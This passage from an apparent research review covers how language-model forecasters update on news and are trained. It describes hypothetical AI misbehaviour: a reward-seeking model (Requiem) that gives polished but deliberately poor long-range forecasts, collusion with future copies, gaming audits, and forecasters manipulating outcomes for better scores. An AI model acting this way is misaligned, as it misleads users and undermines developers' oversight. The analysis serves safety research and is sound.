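Noise in the ratings would lower the slopes, so it cannot explain the positive ones. But the rating model may have read cautious opening sentences as a belief near 0.50 and firm conclusions as a belief further from it, which would produce a positive slope even if the underlying belief never changed. The revisions also came from the models' own reasoning, not from outside evidence.

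*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* tested models with outside evidence. Its test set, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs, each made up of a Metaculus question and a later news item. Models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters forecast each question with and without the news, and the paper compared the difference with the change in the average human forecast over the same period. When the models stated a probability, they matched the human direction (up, down or unchanged) only 22% to 35% of the time. When asked directly which way the news pointed, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model was right nearly half the time. It evidently understood some of the news but could not use it to revise its forecast suitably.

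The paper concludes that models update too cautiously or inconsistently, but its evidence for inconsistency is stronger. The models often changed their forecasts when the human forecast had not changed, and their forecasts were further from the human ones after reading the news than before. Giving the two larger reasoning models all the news since the question opened, rather than just the latest item, made the direction of their updates less accurate. The study's design may also have caused some of the errors, because the models answered on a ten-point scale and saw only a title and headline, while the human forecasters could read anything.

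Akke and colleagues found the opposite bias, updating too much, in five more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose chemistry and biology experiments in batches and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. After the correction for noise, their beliefs still moved too much on every dataset tested, especially after the first results. Akke and colleagues suggest that models become entrenched in their beliefs when they reason without new data and overreact when they receive new data. A forecaster that reads a month of news and then reasons about it at length could make both errors.

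Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If a model does the same, the two errors can cancel in an overall average, so a developer should run the tests separately for quiet months and months with major news. The number of new articles is a poor way to tell these months apart. In ForecastGym, Tao and colleagues found that the size of models' revisions had a correlation of 0.26 with the market's moves but only 0.02 with the arrival of new web pages.

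### Notebooks carried between dates

A model that keeps notes doesn't have to repeat its research, but the notes may also keep it too close to its earlier opinion. In Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues compared models that started fresh on each date with models that kept a notebook of their current assessment, evidence and open questions. The notebook improved the average Brier score for six of twelve models and worsened it for the other six. GPT-5.6 Sol's score improved from 0.554 to 0.546, mainly because it produced fewer unusable answers. On dates where it gave a usable forecast both with and without the notebook, its scores were almost identical.

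Models with notebooks still learned as events unfolded. Their average Brier score improved by 0.059 from the first third of an event to the last, almost as much as without notebooks. Models that recorded more of the new evidence in their notebooks also improved more between their first and last forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across the twelve models. The clearest benefit of the notebooks was a cost reduction of 8% to 33% for the five proprietary models.

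In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues trained one version of their model with a notebook and one without. The version with the notebook did slightly worse, with a Brier score of 0.630 against 0.626, and the gap was larger on a second set of questions (0.545 against 0.528). They suggest the notebook did not help because training rewarded each date separately, so the model earned no reward for notes that improved later forecasts.

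Adding that credit to a bootstrapped chain could teach the model to write notes that discourage revision if the September notes earned a reward whenever the October forecast agreed with September's. Rewarding the notes for how closely the October forecast matched the outcome would not have this effect. Neither study measured whether notebooks made revisions too small. A developer could test this by removing the old probability from the notebook, keeping the evidence, and running the regressions on both versions.

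### When small revisions are right

Small revisions can also be a sign of skill. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small Steps to Accuracy*, found that the most accurate people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament tended to update often and in small steps. Augenblick and Rabin's data may help explain this: across nearly 300 geopolitical events, the average human forecaster's movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty, so many people would have done better by moving less. Moving less would be the wrong correction for a model that already moves too little. Augenblick and Rabin also found that a published algorithm for predicting baseball games moved slightly too little, while prices in a large sports-betting market moved about the right amount.

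The right size for a revision depends on how often the model forecasts. If its forecast for a bill starts at 0.30, the total movement (the sum of squared revisions) should average 0.21 by the time the bill resolves, whether the model forecasts three times or every day. Spread evenly, that means a typical revision of about 0.26 over three steps, or about 0.04 over 120 daily steps. A model can therefore make small daily revisions and still respond fully to the news, as long as earlier revisions do not consistently predict later ones.

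How much a model updates also depends on how good its first forecast was. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven models four increasing levels of evidence and measured how fast the probability on the correct answer rose. If that probability starts at *a* and never falls, the slope of a line fitted through the four forecasts cannot exceed 0.4(1 − *a*) per level. The limit is 0.20 for a model that starts at 0.50 and 0.08 for one that starts at 0.80.

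Bootstrapping can shrink revisions by correcting errors in the earlier forecasts, without making the model update too little. If the September forecast is 0.40 when it should be 0.30, and the November forecasts are correct, the average squared revision is 0.0725. Training the September forecast down to 0.30 reduces that average to 0.0625, and the model still updates fully to the correct November forecasts.

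The way a developer chooses the evidence can make a model look more responsive than it is. In one version of Jenkins and Cardei's experiment, the language model that wrote the evidence knew the outcome but was told not to reveal it. The average probability on the correct answer rose from 0.52 to 0.69, compared with a rise to only 0.57 when the writer did not know the outcome. A check for explicit leaks had flagged less than 2% of the material. The writer without the outcome may have produced weaker evidence, but either way, a test of updating should use evidence chosen by someone who does not know the outcome.

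Research on numerical series such as sales or tourist arrivals treats revisions as a cost, because planners have to act on each forecast. Potosnak, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Forking-Sequences*, measure excess volatility, which penalises a revision only to the extent that it moves away from the eventual value or overshoots it. With *y* as the eventual value, *ŷ*₁ and *ŷ*₂ as successive forecasts and QL as a loss that measures the distance between two values,

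EV = QL(*ŷ*₂, *ŷ*₁) − [QL(*y*, *ŷ*₁) − QL(*y*, *ŷ*₂)]

The first term is the size of the revision, and the term in brackets is the accuracy gained by revising. The measure works less well for yes-or-no questions, because a justified rise from 0.45 to 0.80 in the probability that a bill will pass would count as excess volatility whenever the bill failed. This makes the measure unsuitable as a training penalty.

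Potosnak and colleagues also show that steadier forecasts are not necessarily more accurate. When they trained one type of network on forecasts from every date in a series instead of from separate windows, its typical error fell by 49% but its excess volatility rose by 75%. Averaging successive forecasts of the same value then reduced volatility by 10% to 13%, depending on the network, without hurting accuracy.

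For the bill, averaging the September and October forecasts equally would give 0.375 in October, so the forecast would again move only halfway. Averaging repeated runs from the same date makes the forecasts steadier without shrinking the revision.

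## Long-range forecasts from a model that seeks near-term reward

The methods so far assume that a model gives the best forecast it can and needs training to give a better one. A model might instead be able to forecast a distant event well but have no reason to try. *Recursive forecasting*, a post by Arun that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026, addresses this case. Arun credits most of the ideas to a colleague, Alex Mallen. The post argues for its proposal but reports no experiment.

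### A model with no reason to try

Arun imagines a model called Requiem in August 2032. Its one-week and two-week forecasts are excellent, and its one-month forecasts beat those of the best human forecasters. When it is asked about an election on 7 November, it gives a polished, persuasive analysis that turns out to be poor. It is wrong even about developments before the election that its short-range record suggests it should have predicted.

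The fault lies in how Requiem's developers trained it. They always gave the reward soon after each answer, so they could use real outcomes only for questions that resolved within about a month. For longer questions, another model judged the answer immediately. Requiem therefore learned to forecast accurately about a month ahead, and to answer longer questions in ways the judging model rated highly.

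Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) uses "fitness-seekers" to mean models that mainly want to do well in training, for example by getting a high reward on the current episode. An episode is a set of actions that share one reward. Arun also assumes that the model cares only about rewards that arrive soon in calendar time.

Some evidence supports the first assumption. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and another authority, such as the user, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. As OpenAI's capability training of o3 progressed, before any safety training, the model increasingly did what it believed the grader wanted.

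The experiment did not measure how far ahead the model cares about reward. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026), Redwood researchers guess that a near-future reward-seeking model has a 55% chance of caring only about the current episode. Even that model would not necessarily be short-sighted in Arun's sense, because an episode can last for months. If it cared about a reward three months away, the developer could simply promise one for an accurate three-month forecast.

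### The election, one month at a time

Recursive forecasting replaces the three-month question with a chain of one-month questions.

1. On 7 August, the developer asks what the model will say on 7 September about the forecast it will give on 7 October.
2. On 7 September, the developer asks what the model will forecast on 7 October, and rewards the August answer for being close to this one.
3. On 7 October, the developer asks who will win, and rewards the September answer in the same way.
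4. On 7 November, the result determines the reward for the October answer.

Every reward now arrives within a month. Reasoning backward from the result shows that the August answer is still informative about the election. The bill has the same number of steps, with answers on the first of September, October and November. If the reward is the negative squared error, the model does best in November by giving its true probability, because that answer is scored against the real outcome. In the earlier committee-vote example, that probability is equally likely to be 0.80 or 0.10 after a favourable vote, and is 0.15 after an unfavourable one.

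In October, after a favourable vote, the model has to predict its November answer. Given that this will be an honest 0.80 or 0.10, its best prediction is the average, 0.45. In September, the October answer could be either 0.45 or 0.15, so the model answers 0.30. This is also the true chance that the bill passes, although in September the model seeks only the reward for matching October's answer. The last step can take two months, so a developer whose model seeks reward only one month ahead would add a forecast on 1 December.

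Arun argues that if the model could foresee a mistake in its next answer, the later model would have a reason to avoid it when answering. This assumes that the later model can also recognise the mistake. It may not be able to if, for example, October's prompt omits an important deal from August. If the September model can predict that omission, it gets more reward by predicting the uninformed October answer than by giving the right probability.

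The question must also ask for a number. *Iterative Prediction Markets* proposed a similar chain in which each year's market would predict whether the next leaned toward yes or no. A reader objected that if the final question were whether a die will land on six, every earlier market would settle at 0%, even though the chance is one in six. A developer who asked in September whether the October forecast would exceed 50% would have the same problem. Both possible October forecasts for the bill are below 50%, so the answer would be no whether the bill's chance was 0.30 or 0.03.

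### Similar schemes for human forecasters

In November 2021, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* discussed a chain of prediction markets on whether the US economy will be larger than China's in 2100. Few people would tie up money for that long, so each market would last five years and pay out according to the price of the next one. The last market would pay out according to the actual result.

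Commenters on *Higher-order forecasts*, a post about forecasts of other forecasts, argue that markets about markets are easier to manipulate than markets about facts. They also argue that if few people trade, nobody has a strong reason to expect the next price to match the true probability. This second objection applies to models too, because the September model has a reason to be honest only if it expects the October model to be honest.

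The closest experimental evidence also comes from people. Astral Codex Ten describes a tournament by Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock on questions such as vaccination numbers and commodity prices. One group earned rewards for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say, and another for matching the outcomes. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than an unscored group. So rewarding people for predicting a forecast can motivate real effort. But these forecasters predicted one another's answers to the same question, without a chain of forecasts made at successive dates, and they knew the others were skilled.

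### How the aim differs from TD learning

The chain uses nearly the same update as TD learning: each answer's target is the next answer, and the last answer's target is the outcome. But recursive forecasting is meant to draw out ability the model already has, by changing what earns a reward, while TD learning is meant to make the model forecast better. The developer explains the scheme to the model, including why honest answers earn the most reward, and Arun hopes that this will work fairly well before any training. If the model is a poor forecaster, training on the rewards would improve it, and the method would become more like ordinary TD learning.

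This makes the method harder to evaluate. A poor three-month forecast may mean that the model isn't trying, or only that the question is hard. Requiem's mistakes about intermediate events offer a way to tell which. A developer could ask the model for a three-month forecast with its reasoning, list the events it predicts there for the first month, and then ask it about those events directly. If the direct answers are much more accurate, the model had knowledge that it didn't use in the forecast.

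### What the scheme requires

The developer must control the reward until the last step and be able to trust the final outcome. Suppose the question is whether AI systems will seize power from their developers. A model that expects this would also expect those systems to control its reward, so it would give whatever answer it thought they would reward. Arun suggests using the method mainly for questions that will be settled well before any such takeover. A developer could also ask about an early warning sign, such as safety controls starting to fail. The sign has to come early enough that the last model in the chain still expects its reward to come only from the developer.

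The measurement can also be wrong while the developer remains in control. Arun gives the example of asking which auditing technique will best detect misaligned models. If the developer settles this by testing the techniques on models built with known flaws, the forecaster will favour the technique that does best on those models, even if that technique would miss real misalignment.

Developers should not train another model to elicit favourable forecasts either. If a developer rewarded a second model whenever the forecaster predicted that the second model would pass a future audit, that model could learn to tamper with the audit. Arun also worries that publishing a forecast could change the result it predicts.

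The model must believe that the rewards will arrive as described. If it suspects a test, it may go back to writing whatever looks good. Announcing the scheme in a prompt may not be enough, because models can be suspicious of claims in their context, as Højmark and colleagues note. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), a follow-up to that work, describes prompting a teacher model with invented facts about graders and distilling them into a student. The student learned the facts quickly, but it also learned that they were fake. In this scheme the promised rewards would be real, so a developer could build a record of delivering them, as Arun recommends.

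The backward reasoning fails if the model also seeks the rewards for its other answers. The October answer determines September's reward, so a model that seeks both rewards would keep October's answer close to September's. Summing the rewards over all the dates creates the same incentive, which makes the revisions too small. Arun mentions that a model might collude with its future copies to make rewards easier to earn, but is unsure how serious the risk is.

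### How a small bias adds up

A model may want something besides reward. Arun considers one that also likes to give optimistic answers, and represents this by adding *c* times the forecast to what the model maximises. Write *p* for the answer and *y* for whatever determines its reward, which is the next answer or, at the end, the outcome. With the Brier score as the reward, the model maximises

−E[(*p* − *y*)²] + *cp*

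Setting the derivative to zero gives *p* = E[*y*] + *c*/2, so each forecast is *c*/2 higher than the expected value of the next one. If *c* is 0.04, the November forecasts are 0.02 too high. The October forecasts include this bias and add another 0.02, and the September forecasts add 0.02 more. The total bias in September is 0.06, so the forecast is 0.36 instead of 0.30.

The bias grows with the number of steps. With weekly forecasts from September to the end of December, it could reach about 0.34, which would put the September forecast at 0.64. The developer should therefore make each step as long as the model's horizon allows.

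Under the log score, the same calculation gives

*p* = E[*y*] + *cp*(1 − *p*)

The bias grows more slowly under the log score than under the Brier score, although Arun describes it as compounding exponentially. Only the odds grow exponentially, by about 4% per step when *c* is 0.04. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than 1/4, each step adds at most *c*/4 to the probability, half as much as under the Brier score. If the true probability stays at 0.30, three steps add about 0.026 instead of 0.06. The difference is much larger for rare events. Three steps raise a probability of 0.01 to 0.07 under the Brier score, but only to about 0.011 under the log score.

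These figures assume that *c* is the same for both scores and that the model fully expects to be rewarded. Arun suggests in a footnote that the method might work almost as well if the model believes it will be rewarded only some of the time. This is true for a model that wants only the reward. But for the optimistic model, a 50% chance of being scored halves the weight of the reward, so the Brier bias doubles to 0.04 per step and 0.12 over three steps.

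### Does training remove the bias?

Arun replies that training penalises the bias at every step, because each inflated answer misses the next one. But the penalty is small. A miss of 0.02 worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0004, or 0.0012 over all three steps. Scoring the September forecast of 0.36 directly against the outcome would worsen it by 0.0036. Splitting the forecast into steps makes each reward arrive sooner, but it also reduces the total penalty for this kind of bias.

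New information arriving between forecasts also makes a small bias hard to detect. In the committee-vote example, the September forecast typically changes by 0.15 by October, so detecting an average drop of 0.02 at two standard errors takes about 225 bills. Detecting the same gap between the November forecasts and the outcomes takes about 1,260 resolved bills. Comparing September's forecasts directly with outcomes takes only about 230, because this comparison measures the full bias of 0.06. A developer should therefore make it whenever questions resolve, even if the result is never used to reward the model.

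Comparing a model's successive forecasts does not reveal a bias that they all share. If the model misreads the evidence in the same way on every date, so that all its forecasts are 0.06 too high, only the final comparison with the outcome shows the error. When few questions have resolved, training may barely correct it.

Arun calls the bias "quickly self-correcting" under training, but also says the result depends on how strong the bias is at the start and how efficient the training is. The calculations here support the more cautious statement. They also give less reason to hope that the method will work without training, since nothing would then correct the bias.

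### Would past questions do instead?

One objection in the replies to the post is that developers don't need a chain of promises, because they can ask the model about events that have already happened since its training data ended. The outcome of a three-month question is then available as soon as the model answers. An older model would provide several years of such questions. *AlphaBet* trained a model on resolved events in this way, and Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes fine-tuning for the same purpose by Mantic, which builds forecasting systems.

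For questions that resolve within a few months, developers should first try replaying past questions, which is simpler than recursive forecasting. Replay can't supply outcomes for questions that take longer to resolve than the time since the model's training data ended. A reward-seeking model might also learn to recognize replayed questions, which the developer can score immediately, and try only on those. Recursive forecasting can reward the model on questions that are still open.

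Another reply questions whether the method is good for safety. A model that ignores the distant future has little reason to make long-range plans, and the developer might lose that advantage by building a long-range forecaster from it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, published three days after the proposal, mentions chained forecasts as a possible way to get more useful work from such models. It also acknowledges a similar danger, because models that respond to long-term incentives might respond to those offered by someone other than the developer, and gaming a long-term measurement could do more damage than gaming a short-term one. The paper advises that long-term incentives should probably not make up most of a model's incentives.

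## When published forecasts change later evidence

By publishing the September forecast, the developer can change the bill's chances, which so far have not depended on anyone's forecast. A headline that puts the bill's chances at 30% might lead a wavering sponsor to give up, or a lobbyist to spend more. The model then bases its October forecast on news that its September forecast helped to create.

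Arun describes a case in which several AI labs ask a forecasting system whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. The system predicts that most will speed up. Each lab decides that slowing down alone would be pointless, so it speeds up too. The forecast turns out to be accurate mainly because the labs read it.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank thinks a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They measure a model's loss on the data that its own use produces:

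PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(*Z*; θ) ], with *Z* drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ is the loss, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises when people act on the model's predictions. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower PR. A model with parameters θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on D(θ), so retraining on data from D(θ) leaves it unchanged.

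Suppose that bills of a certain kind pass 20% of the time when nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a forecast *p* changes the chance to

*g*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.5*p*

A model trained on old bills forecasts a 0.2 chance that a bill will pass. Once the developer publishes that forecast, 30% of the bills pass, so the retrained model forecasts 0.3. The next rounds of publishing and retraining give 0.35 and 0.375, and the forecasts approach 0.4. A forecast of 0.4 is stable because publishing it makes the chance of passing 0.4.

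If the developer publishes *p*, the expected Brier score is *p*² − 2*p g*(*p*) + *g*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.1*p*. The optimal forecast is therefore 0, even though 20% of the bills then pass. It scores 0.20, better than the accurate, stable forecast's 0.24, because a low forecast makes the result easier to predict. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, treat this gap as a reason to minimise PR directly. That makes sense for a bank that wants fewer losses, but people who read a forecast need it to match the event's actual chance.

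Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data shift when the parameters change, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly its gradient changes. For a single probability scored by squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition holds if the event's probability changes by less than the forecast does. In the example, the probability changes by half as much, and each round of retraining halves the forecast's distance from 0.4. They also give a case with no stable forecast, in which the event is certain if the forecast is below 0.5 and impossible otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0.

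### Two self-confirming answers

A steeper response can have more than one stable forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast worries them, and the chance of a run becomes

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

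The fixed points of *f* are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so a published forecast at any of these values turns out to be accurate. The slope of *f* is greater than 1 at 0.6, so retraining moves a forecast that is slightly off 0.6 further away. A model that starts below 0.6 ends at 0.1, and one that starts above it ends at 0.9. If two newspapers' models began at 0.55 and 0.65, both could end up with accurate forecasts, the first for a bank that will probably survive and the second for a bank that will probably fail.

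### How an error returns through the news

A published forecast can affect later forecasts without affecting the event. Suppose traders copy the September forecast for the bill and push up its market price, while the votes in the legislature stay the same. In October, the model treats the higher price as independent evidence for its September forecast.

Suppose the right forecast is 0.30, the model's reading of the news is always too favourable by *b*, and a share *k* of any error in the September forecast returns through prices and commentary. The average October forecast is then

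0.30 + *b* + *k*(*p* − 0.30)

When the September forecast is trained toward October's, it settles where the two are equal, at *p* = 0.30 + *b*/(1 − *k*). If *b* is 0.05, it settles at 0.35 with no echo, at 0.40 when half the error returns, and at 0.55 when four fifths returns. The average revision is zero in all three cases, so the training loss does not reflect the growing error.

Outcomes correct this kind of error, because only 30% of the bills pass. Giving the outcome half the weight in the September target lowers the settled forecast from 0.40 to about 0.33. Outcomes can't correct for a forecast that changes whether a bill passes, because the outcomes then depend on the forecast.

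Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) measured a similar loop in house prices in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*. They studied the Zestimate, a valuation that the property site Zillow publishes for 104 million US homes. To separate its effect from other influences on prices, they used sudden changes in the estimates when Zillow updated its algorithm in 2019. A 1% higher estimate raised a home's listing price by 0.733%. Zillow then used the listing price to update its estimates for that home and similar ones. For a given listing price, a 1% higher updated estimate raised the sale price by 0.081%.

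In simulations, a single error soon faded, because each effect was smaller than the change that caused it and because the algorithm averages over many homes. In data from the pandemic, random disturbances to local markets in March 2020 also disappeared within a few months. A constant bias is a greater concern, because it enters again with every estimate and does not average out. If each new estimate copied the listing price, *k* would be 0.733 and a constant bias would grow to about 3.7 times its original size.

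This influence can also be useful. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* finds that Zillow's home value estimates benefit buyers and sellers on average, mainly because they reduce sellers' uncertainty, which lets sellers wait for a buyer who values the home more.

### Market prices and election odds

If a model's published forecast moves the price in a prediction market, the model may still see the effect when it reads that market weeks later. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed bets in markets on Manifold. For each of 817 markets, they chose at random whether to push the price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5 or leave it alone. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days, even though the bets contained no information. Prices were harder to move in markets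 with more traders and in markets where another platform covered the same question.

Rasooly and Rozzi contrast this with an earlier experiment at racetracks, where the effect of random bets vanished within about 20 minutes. Racetrack bettors learn the result almost at once and see similar races every day. A little-traded market on a bill months from a vote is more like the markets on Manifold.

Market odds also reach models through the news. The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026) describes live odds spreading through social media and coverage of the US midterm elections. Yoon (2026), in *Will Prediction Markets Affect Democracy?*, notes that Polymarket partners with the news publisher Dow Jones and the newsletter platform Substack. A developer who removes market prices from the prompt may therefore still find them quoted in the articles.

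Election forecasts may affect the vote itself. In experiments reported in *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) found that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and lowered turnout. In survey data on the 2016 presidential election, they also found that people who expected a decisive result were less likely to report voting, though this is only a correlation. Under the statistics blog post *about those claims that the election forecasts hurt the democrats in november* (2021), one commenter argues that polls can easily sway a primary with many similar candidates but have much less effect on a two-party general election.

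No published study appears to have measured how a language model's own forecasts changed the evidence it later read.

### Why the usual tests pass

When the published forecast for the bills in the linear example has settled at 0.4, 40% of them pass. The forecasts are calibrated, and if the model reads later news correctly, its revisions are unpredictable and its forecasts move as much as they should. But only 20% of the bills would have passed if the developer had published nothing. The tests can't detect this difference because they compare forecasts only with each other and with outcomes that occurred after people had read the forecasts.

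In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can change people's behavior and make the forecast wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence events and still be calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that an algorithm can always find such forecasts efficiently, even when a small change in the forecast sharply changes how people respond, if the forecaster can choose randomly between numbers.

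Perdomo also shows that a forecaster can pass calibration tests and still forecast poorly. Suppose the chance of an event is always 0.01 above the published forecast when that forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise. A forecaster who picks at random between 0.5 and a slightly higher number passes every calibration test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike. But the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their expected Brier score is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecaster who always announced 0 would score 0.01.

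Medicine has the same difficulty. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor forecast, those patients do worse and the forecast looks right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that such a harmful model can still rank patients well after doctors start using it. The paper also proves that a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it does not improve treatment decisions, because outcomes have not changed where treatment matters. A developer can apply this result by checking the same model's calibration on similar bills with and without publication. If the model is calibrated in both cases, publishing probably made little difference.

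### When the score rewards influence

Ordinary retraining fits a model to outcomes that its forecasts have affected, but does not reward it for affecting them, whereas a forecaster who chooses forecasts to get the best score has a reason to influence outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it, that is, if it is a fixed point. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with exactly one honest forecast in which a different forecast scores better. If people's response to forecasts is smooth and drawn from a broad range of possibilities, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it is an extreme such as 0 or 1.

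They also limit the size of the error. For a yes-or-no question and the Brier score, the best-scoring report *p* differs from the resulting chance by at most

*L* × |*p* − 0.5|

where *L* is the steepest slope of the response. In the linear example, the best report is 0 and the resulting chance is 0.2, within the limit of 0.25. If publishing instead made the chance 0.3 + 0.25*p*, the honest report would still be 0.4, but the best-scoring one would be 0.35. The chance would then be 0.3875, and the error of 0.0375 equals the limit. The gain in expected Brier score is only about 0.001, so the incentive is weak when the forecast has little influence.

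In the bank example the incentive is much stronger. Both stable forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9, have an expected Brier score of 0.09. Publishing a forecast of 1 raises the chance of a bank run to 0.946 and improves the expected score to 0.054.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that keep the error as small as desired, as long as the slope has a known limit. These rules must penalize mistakes vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained this way might forecast badly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 random responses, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

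They recommend changing the procedure instead, by holding the resulting probabilities fixed while choosing the forecast. Repeated retraining does this, and under suitable conditions it leads to honest reports. The starting point then determines which fixed point the model reaches (a forecast that stays accurate after it is published), so the model doesn't select the one with the best score. In a chain of forecasts, training toward stored later forecasts also keeps the target fixed. In reinforcement learning, a developer could publish one answer and train on separate answers to the same prompt. The training answers would then all be scored against the same outcome, which none of them influenced.

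### Withholding forecasts

The simplest protection is to keep forecasts on training questions private until the questions resolve, and to avoid trading on those forecasts, because a trade can move a price as much as published news can. The drawback is that a public forecasting service could not train on the questions it answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a system that, with a small probability, hides its answer from everyone and later scores it automatically against the result. The system publishes all other answers and gets no reward for them. Its best strategy is therefore to forecast what would happen if nobody read the answer, and it gains nothing by manipulating readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a causal diagram of the design, in which no path leads from the world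 where the answer is published to the reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing that raised the profit to 7.8. Only a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true for that company.

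The design also wastes data. If the developer withholds its forecasts on one question in twenty, only fifty of a thousand resolved questions can be used for training. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding one answer and then publishing another to the same question, so the developer has to withhold all the forecasts in a chain together. For the bill, these are the September, October and November forecasts. If the developer withheld each one independently with a probability of 0.1, all three would be hidden for only one bill in a thousand.

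Randomly withholding forecasts lets the developer measure the influence of publication. If publication raises the pass rate from 0.2 to 0.4, about 40 bills in each group are enough to detect the effect at two standard errors. Detecting a change of 0.02 in bills with a 0.30 chance of passing would take about 4,200 in each group. Detecting an equal shift in the October forecasts would take only about 450 in each group if those forecasts have a standard deviation of about 0.15. However, the developer wouldn't know whether publication had changed the bills' chances or only the news about them. The comparison also fails if publishing a forecast for one bill affects a bill in the withheld group.

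### Conditional forecasts

A developer can also ask the model directly for the chance that the bill passes if nobody publishes a forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which hidden answers occur only in the system's internal model of the world, so users can read every real answer. This saves data, but it requires an accurate model of what would happen without publication, and checking its accuracy requires actually withholding some forecasts. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that, in one setting, this kind of baseline forecast stays the same under retraining but doesn't minimise the loss after deployment.

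People often want a warning to describe what will happen if no one acts on it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the rise. In the paper's simplified version, any forecast above 0.5 triggers distancing, and no single forecast can be right. But two conditional forecasts can both be right, one of many cases if the government does nothing and one of few cases if it imposes distancing. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the government's response, and when nothing else affects both that response and the outcome.

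Ordinary proper scores can still reward false conditional forecasts. Suppose a bill's sponsors can use one of two procedures, which give it a 0.5 and a 0.1 chance of passing, and will pick whichever has the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead them to the first, where the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first procedure has a chance of only 0.05, the sponsors choose the second, so the false claim is never tested and the expected score improves to 0.09. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scores fail in general in this setting, and offer two remedies. One ties the forecaster's score to how well the decision turns out for the person making it. The other scores the forecaster on an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities that result.

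*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) discusses another remedy, in which the decision-maker sometimes picks an option at random so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. Frequent random picks mean the sponsors often use the worse procedure, but if the picks are very rare, training needs an enormous amount of data. The paper instead proposes making several forecasters compete for a fixed total reward.

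Replaying past questions avoids the loop because a new forecast cannot change news that has already been published. But like withheld forecasts, replay teaches the model what happens when nobody sees its forecast. In the linear example, the model would learn to forecast 0.2, and publishing that forecast would raise the chance to 0.3.

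## Testing the trained forecaster

The simplest way to train on a question with several forecast dates is to score each date's forecast against the outcome. This method needs no frozen copies of the model, no lambda and no later forecasts as targets. A bootstrapped model has to beat a model trained this way, because beating the untrained model would only show that some kind of training helps.

### The result to beat

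In *AlphaBet*, published in October 2026, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 resolved events with three to ten forecast dates each, for a total of 3,965 event-date tasks. On each date, the model searched the news available by then. A second copy trained on the same events but with only one date per event, evenly split among early, middle and late in the events' lives. Both copies made the same number of attempts per update.

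The table gives their Brier scores on 230 later events, on the 0-to-2 scale.

| Model | Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.771 | 0.749–0.792 |
| Untrained | 0.731 | 0.685–0.777 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.619–0.714 |
| Trained on several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.574–0.677 |

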